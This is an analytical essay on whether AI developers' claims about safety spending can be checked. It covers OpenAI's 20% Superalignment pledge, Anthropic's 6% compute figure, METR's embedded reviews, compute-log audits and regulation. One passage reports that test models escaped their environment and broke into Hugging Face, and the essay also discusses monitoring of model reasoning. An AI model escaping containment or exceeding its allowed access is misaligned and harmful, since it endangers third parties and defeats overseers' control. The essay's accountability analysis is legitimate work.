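| 5% of the July 2023 chips, every year | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 100 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

The most generous reading is worth fifteen times as much as the least generous, although all of them use the words "20%".

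The only published figure for the team's share of compute comes from an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it got 1% to 2% of the company's compute. In the example, that is 100 to 200 chips in the first year, less than half of what the team would have got under even the 5% reading. The figure fits only the reading that leaves nearly all the compute to the last year.

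OpenAI could argue, though weakly, that the team lasted only ten months and so the company never had the chance to catch up in the fourth year. But according to The New Yorker, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told Leike to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. That would be an odd thing to say if most of the commitment wasn't due until 2027.

A better defence is that the people quoted were counting one team's compute, while the longer version of the pledge covered all work on the problem. If other teams were using a lot of compute for the same research, the share was higher than 2%. OpenAI hasn't published a figure that would show whether they were.

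A share of "compute" also depends on the unit. One researcher told The New Yorker that most of the team's compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Counting chips or chip-hours would then overstate what the team had, and counting calculations performed would give a lower share.

All the people who gave estimates were anonymous, some of them may have spoken to both publications, and most were close to a team that had lost an internal dispute over resources. They also had reason to keep quiet, because departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it. The company said it was changing those terms. Leike did speak publicly, writing when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

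OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment. It disputed The New Yorker's report that researchers believed the company was saving its better hardware for work that made money, but this didn't deny the 1% to 2% figure. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's resignation by thanking him and saying that safety work had to keep up with each new model.

Leike also told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI therefore got part of the benefit when it announced the pledge, before it had allocated any chips. The magazine wrote that the promised compute could be worth more than $1 billion.

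### What witnesses said under oath

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026, was a chance to get a figure for the cost of safety under oath. Musk claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a separate safety team that OpenAI dissolved in late 2024. She said the mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of safety work. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of compute, and said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

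Campbell wasn't on the Superalignment team, but Sutskever had led it. He testified that its work was the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Neither account of the testimony includes a figure for the team's compute. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict isn't evidence about the 20%.

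### A different 20%

In August 2026 OpenAI published a second 20% figure, this time saying what it was a percentage of. The month before, models it was testing for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. On 7 August an unreleased model, Astra, did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk. In response, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described tighter security and more monitoring of what its models write as they reason.

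Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used for the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for it. The system covers only the riskiest work. If that work were a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add about 5% to the company's total. Someone could easily apply the 20% to everything OpenAI runs, which would repeat the mistake that CEPS found in Mueller's AI Act estimate.

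Some of this cost isn't clearly safety spending either. A company whose models have just broken into another firm's computers would tighten its security even if it cared only about lawsuits and its own trade secrets. The baseline, meaning what the company would spend without any concern for safety, is therefore well above zero, and the same monitoring serves both safety and the company's own interests.

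OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. These decisions may delay revenue, which is a cost that would not appear on an invoice. Capitalised cost raises the same problem in drug research. A developer that wanted a high figure could count every week of delayed sales as safety spending, and a critic could answer that the chips kept running in the meantime.

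The critic would have some evidence. Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had "shifted resources towards safety". OpenAI later published a chart of how it was using its chips, and The Next Web reported the figures in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In the week after 7 August, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%.

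Those two percentages reveal something that OpenAI may not have meant to publish. Unless total use grew that week, the chips that other models gained can't outnumber the ones that Astra-class models lost. Astra-class models must therefore have had at least 22% of the chips beforehand. (With 22.5 chips out of 100, a 59.2% cut frees 13.3 chips, and a 17.2% rise in the other 77.5 uses up exactly 13.3.)

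The chart also shows that OpenAI can track its compute by model from week to week, which it would need to do to report safety compute. But the chart sorts chips by model rather than by purpose, so an experiment to test whether Astra deceives its users and a training run to make Astra a better programmer would both appear under Astra. OpenAI was also using smaller training jobs to test its safeguards, so some of the rise in other models may have been safety work.

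### What companies tell investors and the public

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its public share offering on 26 October 2026. The cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) present safety as a matter of corporate governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its work affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board.

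None of this commits Anthropic to spending a particular amount. A company could satisfy all of it whether it spent 2% or 40% of its research budget on safety. American accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development spending, but not to list safety research separately. Anthropic could volunteer a figure in its prospectus, and investors could sue if it were false.

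Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), lists ten main takeaways. They include $131 billion of cash on hand and roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, but no amount for safety. He thought the company was playing down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". He often criticizes the big AI developers, but the company does have an incentive to play down safety spending, since potential investors may see a large safety budget as lost profit.

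Safety spending is even harder to determine when a developer belongs to a larger company. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta each report research spending as one total, which covers far more than AI. The most recent review of their safety practices, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), credits Google DeepMind with a broader safety framework and Meta with paying people who find flaws that could lead to catastrophes, but neither finding concerns staff or budget. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team".

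### What outsiders have estimated

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Seven outside experts gave the grades, and the highest was Anthropic's C+. The indicators include technical safety research and support for outside researchers, but none has a title that refers to money, staff or compute.

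The index therefore measures what companies visibly do, which can be quite different from what they spend. Publishing a good whistleblowing policy costs almost nothing and raises a company's grade, but a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on safety research that fails or stays secret and get little credit for it.

The grades also partly measure openness. The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai) took the top five places, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. Answering is one of the indicators, but a company that ignores surveys may also neglect safety, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap in grades comes from not answering. The same uncertainty applies to the finding about xAI, which didn't answer.

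Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates for stronger action on AI risk. It also reported an objection from Mistral, the French developer that came last. Mistral releases models that customers can modify, and it argued that the index penalises this approach because customers build in the safety controls they need. If so, a figure for Mistral's safety spending would also understate the full cost of safety for its models, because customers pay part of it.

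In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to measure the companies' safety effort through their publications. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, which surprised him because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety. The margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

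Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its safety research on a separate website that Finke hadn't searched, and he agreed to add it. He had also warned that a blog post and a research paper don't take the same amount of work.

The more serious objection is that companies publish their safety research but keep most of what makes their main models better. For example, a company might have 20 safety researchers who each publish one paper a year, and 80 others working on its main model who publish only 8 between them. Safety would be 20% of the effort but 71% of the papers. If the company also had a science division that published 60 papers on biology and weather, as DeepMind does on a larger scale, the safety share of papers would drop to 23%. That is close to 20% only because two errors cancel out. Counting papers could show whether one company's output is changing, if its publishing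 habits stay the same, but it can't rank companies.

Epoch AI, a research institute, looked at spending instead, but found enough data to break it down for only three companies, all for 2025. The table gives each category as a share of total expenses.

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January–September | Z.ai, January–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
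| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The breakdown has no category for safety, and Epoch AI couldn't have added one from its sources. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's own projections, so Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. They are also out of date, because Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.5 billion in all of 2025 to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

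The table still shows how much room there is for disagreement. Each 1% of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 was worth $41 million. If safety work used a tenth of that compute, the company could truthfully report spending 10% of research compute, 9% of revenue or 4% of total expenses on safety. A share of a twentieth or a quarter would fit the published figures equally well. Safety researchers' salaries would be an additional cost, counted in the row for staff.

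### What regulation will cost

The best-documented forecast of what AI regulation will cost is still the €31 billion that Mueller calculated for the EU's AI Act in 2021. CEPS, whose study he had used, disputed both his denominator and his baseline. Neither side has a measured cost to cite, because the rules the forecast covers aren't in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems.

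Mueller's estimate covered five years. If he was counting from 2021, the period ended before the high-risk rules began, so companies had spent money only on preparing for them. Concluding from this that his forecast was too high by almost the whole €31 billion would be as unfair as judging EPA's incinerator forecast by total spending when owners had closed or cancelled many of the plants.

A fairer test would check each part of the calculation:

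cost = AI investment × share that is high-risk × share of the requirements not already met × 17%

Mueller's result implies about €182 billion of AI investment, assuming that all of it is in high-risk systems and that companies were not already meeting any of the requirements. If 10% of the investment is in high-risk systems, as CEPS assumed, the cost is €3.1 billion. If companies were also already meeting half of the requirements, it falls to about €1.5 billion. If 30% is in high-risk systems and companies were meeting none of the requirements, it is €9.3 billion. The investment figure predates the release of ChatGPT, so it could be wrong by more than any other figure in the calculation.

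Researchers may be able to observe the share of systems that are high-risk once companies have to classify them. The share of requirements already met will be harder to measure. Companies that prepared for the August 2026 deadline have already changed how they work, so a study that starts in December 2027 will count some of the law's cost as ordinary good practice. The Cluster Rule study had the same problem, because many paper mills had cut their dioxin releases before the rule existed.

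## Which of these checks would work on AI safety spending?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This claim is much easier to test than OpenAI's 20% pledge because it has a clear denominator and dates. A tester would still need to see the records, know what Anthropic counted as safety work, and look at other weeks.

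The checks on drug costs, environmental rules and green spending each worked under particular conditions, such as a permit market or a law that made Shell publish a number. Only some of those conditions hold for AI developers.

### One set of records, four percentages

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute in a year, 400 of them for research. A dedicated safety team uses 10 units. All research with some safety purpose, including the team's, uses 80.

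| What counts as safety | Share of all compute (1,000) | Share of research compute (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The dedicated team (10) | 1% | 2.5% |
| All research with some safety purpose (80) | 8% | 20% |

All four percentages are accurate, and the largest is twenty times the smallest. The developer could still mislead people in several ways. It could report 30 units for the team when its records show 10. It could announce that 20% of its compute goes to safety, when safety gets 20% of research compute and 8% of all compute. Or it could truthfully say that 20% of its research compute goes to safety, and let people assume its safety team is eight times as large as it is.

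Anthropic's 6% is also a share of research compute. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, research compute made up 42% of Anthropic's expenses and compute for serving customers made up 28%, which implies that research took about 60% of compute spending. If that split still held in July 2026, the 6% would be about 3.6% of all compute.

### Computing jobs leave logs

A drug company often can't say how much of its early laboratory work went toward a particular drug. Compute is easier to trace, because someone starts each experiment and it runs on particular chips for a certain time. Anthropic has described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

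*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company could turn its computing logs into published totals. The method is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but most of it would also suit claims about safety spending. The company records every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the person responsible, and the code and data. It converts the different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into categories. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

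In their invented example, research that makes models more capable takes 64% of compute. Other research takes 4%, and programs that watch for misuse take another 4%. The rest serves customers or sits idle.

Publishing the conversion ratios would help in cases like that of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly got most of its compute from the company's oldest chips. Frequent reports would help because the total changes within months. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company growing fourfold a year grows by about 41% a quarter. If the developer in the example divided this quarter's safety compute by last quarter's total, its 8% would become 11%. If its safety team stayed the same size for a year, the team's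 share would fall from 1% to 0.25%.

Logs record what a job ran, but often not what it was for. When a company trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, the model may become both less willing to help with a crime and better at following a customer's instructions. The compute for that training is a joint cost, like the soot filter in the factory example, so no measurement can divide it between safety and usefulness.

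The only way to settle a joint cost is to adopt a rule. Dean and Larsen count compute as "capabilities" if it makes models more capable at all, even when it also makes them safer. Suppose that 50 of the 80 safety units go to training that does both, 20 to tests for dangerous behaviour and 10 to the dedicated team. Under this rule, only 30 units count as safety, or 7.5% of research compute. The share rises to almost 14% (55 units) if the company splits the joint work evenly, and to 20% if it counts all of the joint work as safety.

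In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend a similar bias. They think it is much better to label harmless work as capabilities than to miss work that speeds up AI progress. They point out that calling everything a company does capabilities work would be simple and hard to cheat, but would leave no compute set aside for safety research.

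A strict rule would give a developer that wanted a good score a reason to fund safety research with no commercial use, even though the safety research that companies find most useful often also improves their products. The best remedy is probably to publish both ends of the range. The developer in the example would report that 7.5% of its research compute went to work with only a safety purpose and 20% to work with some safety purpose. Tufts similarly reports both the out-of-pocket and the capitalised cost of a drug.

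Companies could still cheat. Dean and Larsen list seven ways to attack their basic method and conclude that it isn't robust enough by itself. A company might run some of its research on outside chips that its logs don't cover. If a developer with 80 units of safety research out of 400 moved 100 units of ordinary research to those chips, its safety share would appear to rise from 20% to 27%. A company might also label capabilities research as safety research, which would help it stay under a limit or look responsible.

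One defence is for the developer to pick about 30 non-capabilities projects at random, in proportion to the compute they used, and publish descriptions of them. Suppose the developer wrongly put all 80 units in that category. If each unit were a separate project, about 19 of the 30 descriptions would describe training that also improves its products, and readers would probably notice.

Dean and Larsen think that further measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be 60 units in the example, while the safety work is only 80. An audit could therefore be accurate enough to confirm that capabilities research takes about two-thirds of a company's compute but too rough to confirm the share that goes to safety.

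### Expert review of confidential data

The Office of Technology Assessment could review the Tufts survey because Tufts supplied data and company managers agreed to interviews, but its review was limited because it never saw the accounts. Outside experts have had better access to at least one AI developer.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data that included training compute and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the data included training compute "in each domain". These are close to the records that a check on safety spending would need.

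METR was investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not auditing the 6% figure, but its remit may cover that too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has a section on how the company allocates compute, and says the outside evaluators the company plans to embed will monitor metrics such as those in the post. Those evaluators could ask to see how Anthropic arrived at 6%.

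The METR review also caught a sentence that was accurate but left the wrong impression. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A reviewer with this access could similarly point out that a 20% safety share was mostly joint work.

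METR also disagreed with Anthropic publicly, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Trade secrets limit what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

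A safety share should be less sensitive than the number of chips, and Anthropic published its 6% voluntarily. Percentages can still reveal something, as OpenAI's chart of Astra-class models did. But a company could let an evaluator see the totals and publish only the percentages, which is close to what GAO offered drug makers in 1974.

A harder problem is whether the reviewers are independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

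METR doesn't take payment for this work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used for data analysis. Gyges wrote before the November reports came out. METR contradicted Anthropic and disclosed the scale of the redactions, which is some evidence that it can act independently. That doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority, because Anthropic still decides whether METR keeps its access. The drug makers had the same power over GAO, which lost its access when they withdrew their cooperation.

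In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, an earlier account of its work with outside testers, describes their independent work as producing a claim about a particular capability of a model. An assessor whose scope is a model's behaviour has no right to ask how many chips the safety teams get. The new assessors could therefore check OpenAI's spending only if their agreements cover how it allocates resources.

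### A confidential survey

The US Census Bureau's survey of pollution costs got fairly honest answers because it kept them confidential, even from regulators. It also covered thousands of factories, so the published totals didn't reveal any one firm's costs. There are only a few leading AI developers, and it would be easy to work out individual companies' figures from a total for five. If one company used half the compute, the industry average would mostly reflect that company's figure.

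The closest equivalent in AI is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies gave METR private information about their models, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could publish. METR designed the exercise to be repeated, so it could ask about safety compute in a later round.

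The answers would be less trustworthy than those in the Census survey, because AI developers want METR to think well of them, whereas paper mills gained nothing from impressing the Census Bureau. Taking part is also voluntary, and companies with small safety budgets would be the most likely to decline. Light and Warburton suspected the same of drug firms with low costs in the Tufts survey.

### Compelled reporting

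Medicare gets drug makers to report their research costs because it defined those costs and can penalise companies that don't report them. No government demands an equivalent figure for AI safety.

The EU comes closest, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise that management will oversee the allocation of appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute, to the people responsible for managing the most serious risks. But the code doesn't set a minimum, define safety spending or require companies to publish an amount. In the worked example, the developer could argue that its safety team's 10 units were appropriate, and a critic would have no number in the code to cite against it.

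The promise could still be useful, because it gives the European Commission a reason to ask how a company decided what was appropriate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could ask every signatory for the same breakdown of compute, which would be the first step towards comparable figures. Companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, aren't bound by this promise but still have to meet the Act's requirements.

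The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These may include some budgets, but press accounts of the subpoenas don't mention safety spending. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices, so it could pursue a false spending claim that influenced consumers. It would be difficult to show that a statement about research compute influenced them, because such statements mostly interest investors, officials and job applicants.

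Congress could subpoena the information. Mowshowitz, endorsing a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper, urged Congress to subpoena METR's full report on Anthropic. Congress had the same power throughout the dispute over drug costs, but by 1993 no committee had used it to get the cost data.

### Estimates from public accounts

Researchers could estimate drug costs from company filings when a small firm had only one or two drugs, because its total research spending was close to the cost of developing them. AI safety has no equivalent, because no leading developer works only on safety. Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute, but they can't see how much of it goes to safety.

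Estimates of total compute are fairly good. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing is 1.64 million. With the same relative margin, the developer's total of 1,000 units would have a range of about 720 to 1,260, so 80 units of safety work would be 6% to 11% of the total.

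The estimates are less certain for other developers. A leaked OpenAI estimate put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Analysts also have to decide whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to run a developer's models for their own customers, and this choice could change a total by 10% to 25%. For Google DeepMind and Meta, advanced AI is hard to separate from the rest of the company.

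Suppliers' filings add some detail. SpaceX's prospectus lists an agreement to sell computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, but Anthropic's larger deals with Google and Amazon appear only within those companies' totals. An outsider could not determine from any of these records whether the chips ran safety tests. Public accounts would therefore expose a developer that lied about its total spending by a factor of two, but not one that lied about its safety work.

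### Prices and looking back

Sulphur dioxide permits had a useful price because each covered one ton of gas and many power plants traded them. People also trade chip time, so an analyst can estimate what 80 units of compute would cost. But nobody trades units of safety, and researchers haven't agreed on what a unit would be. If governments limited capabilities compute and let companies trade allowances, the price would show what the limit cost them at the margin, but not what they spent on safety.

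The lack of a unit also rules out Tufts's calculation, which divided spending by the number of approved drugs. Safety research has no comparable output to count. A failed drug project ends with a decision to stop, but a safety project can end with a paper, a new test or the discovery that a method doesn't work, and each of these might be worth a great deal or very little.

Auditors can verify the amount spent without counting outputs, though. EPA's economists could look back at the incinerator rule because owners had reported what equipment they installed and what it cost. Some AI safeguards could be checked the same way. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of the work it covers, so an auditor could compare that figure with the logs a year later. This would work less well for research, where the company decides afterwards what an experiment was for. Checking research this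 way would work best if the company had sorted its projects into categories before they started.

A developer would also have to keep the logs and state its promise clearly in writing. In July 2023, OpenAI could have recorded how many chips it had, what share the Superalignment team would get each year and which other teams would count toward the promise. An auditor could then have settled the dispute about the 20% quickly by checking the quarterly compute budgets.

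### A common list and an auditor

The EU's list of green activities exposed the difference between Shell's 12% and 1.5% because it defined both what counted as green and the total to divide by. Companies then had to publish the result. The November 2026 proposals by Dean and Larsen and by Westover and Sheffield are early drafts of such a list for compute, but no authority has adopted either.

A list for AI would be harder to maintain than the green one. A wind turbine stays in the same category, but a technique that starts as safety research can become a standard part of every product within a year or two. Developers would also lobby over the definitions, as governments did over gas. Even an imperfect list would make public the choices about what counts as safety spending, and if companies reported each category separately, people who disagreed could adjust the figures.

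Assurance depends on written criteria and on records that an auditor can test. AI developers could have both if they published a definition of safety work and kept logs like those that Dean and Larsen describe. An accountant could draw a sample of jobs labelled as safety work, check who started them and confirm the total. Someone who understands AI would need to judge whether an experiment really was safety research. Anthropic is working with both METR and Accenture, a consulting firm, so a joint review is possible. In September 2026 it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

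An auditor can't fix a loose definition. If the developer's published rules count all research with some safety purpose, the auditor should approve the 20%, just as a verifier would have approved the total for Shell's renewables segment.

### Whistleblowers and legal liability

DWS's green claims were discredited because an executive with internal documents spoke out and regulators had the power to act on the evidence. Insiders have also been the best source on AI safety compute, since the only estimates of the Superalignment team's share came from them. But they were anonymous, and no regulator checked their accounts against OpenAI's records.

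California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, gives some protection to employees who report a serious danger to the public or a violation of SB 53. A small safety budget probably wouldn't be either. The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and bans materially false statements about whether they follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the compute disclosure in this framework at first, so that a false figure could break the law. They want companies to move it later to financial reports or another channel with heavier penalties.

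False statements in a prospectus already carry such penalties. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement or misleading omission in the prospectus, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason to check the numbers. The SEC doesn't check the numbers for them, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus warns that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy.

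This protection covers only what the company includes in its prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A court can't test a general commitment to safety the way it can test a percentage.

The false figure would also have to matter to a reasonable investor, and the damages depend on how far the share price fell. A company that overstated its safety spending might be more profitable than its investors thought, so any fall would probably come from harm to its reputation, as it did at DWS.

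The table shows how each check would work against the ways the developer in the example might mislead people, assuming the reviewers, regulators and auditors have access to the logs.

| Check | Reports 30 units for the team instead of 10 | Says 20% of "compute", not "research compute" | Says 20% of research compute, mostly joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of confidential data | Catches it | Catches it | Can explain it to the public, unless redacted |
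| Public accounts | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Compelled reporting with penalties | Catches it if someone audits the reports | Catches it if the form sets the total | Catches it only if the form defines safety |
| Market price | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Looking back at logs | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it unless projects had labels beforehand |
| Confidential survey | Reduces the motive | Catches it if the form sets the total | Depends on the question |
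| Common list | Misses it without an audit | Catches it | Catches it |
| Assurance | Catches it | Catches it | Passes it if the company's definition allows it |
| Whistleblowers and enforcement | Catches it if someone speaks | Catches it if someone speaks | Catches it only if insiders use a stricter definition |

The claim in the last column is the hardest to catch and probably the most tempting, because a company can make it without reporting a false number. A common list and an auditor with access to the logs would together deal with all three. Developers could set this up without a new law, but a company that expected to look bad would have little reason to join.

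### Is spending the wrong thing to check?

Many people would say that checking safety spending is misplaced, because the public cares whether AI systems are safe, not what companies paid to make them so. One developer might spend 20% of its research compute on projects that achieve nothing, while another finds a good method with 2%. Publishing the share spent on safety also encourages companies to raise it by relabelling research or running expensive safety experiments that nobody needs. Regulators usually limit a factory's emissions and let the owner find the cheapest way to comply. On this view, outside experts should judge how dangerous the models are, as METR did when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

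A related proposal is to judge companies by their actions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei listed actions that he said had cost the company commercially, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, support for SB 53, the delayed release of a model called Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin had listed actions that counted against the company, such as deals for $500 billion of compute and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

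Outsiders can see most of these actions, so they are better signals than a spending figure that nobody can confirm. But they also have a baseline problem, because a company might have done the same things for other reasons. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each item on his list. Mowshowitz accepts that the actions were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. Each man also chose his own examples, so the lists are a poor measure of the company's overall effort.

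The argument for checking results is strongest when deciding whether to release a particular model. Permission should depend on whether the developer solved the problem, not on how much it spent. The argument is weaker for risks from models that don't exist yet. No test of ChatGPT in 2023 could have shown whether the Superalignment team's research was on track, but the compute budget could have shown whether OpenAI was paying for it.

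Results are also harder to measure in AI than in pollution control. An instrument in a chimney measures sulphur dioxide directly, while a safety test covers only the situations its designers thought of. A year without a disaster is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the models may not yet have been capable of causing one.

Spending figures can also help explain results. OSHA's rules on coke ovens and lead seemed much cheaper than forecast until researchers found that companies hadn't fully complied. Measurements of the air alone wouldn't have explained why workers were still exposed. Similarly, a developer whose models keep failing safety tests might be spending too little or spending a lot on methods that don't work, which call for different remedies.

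A simpler reason to check spending claims is that companies also benefit from making them. Leike described OpenAI's pledge as an effective way to keep staff. People who chose to work there because of the pledge needed to know whether the company kept it, and they couldn't have learned that from tests of its models.
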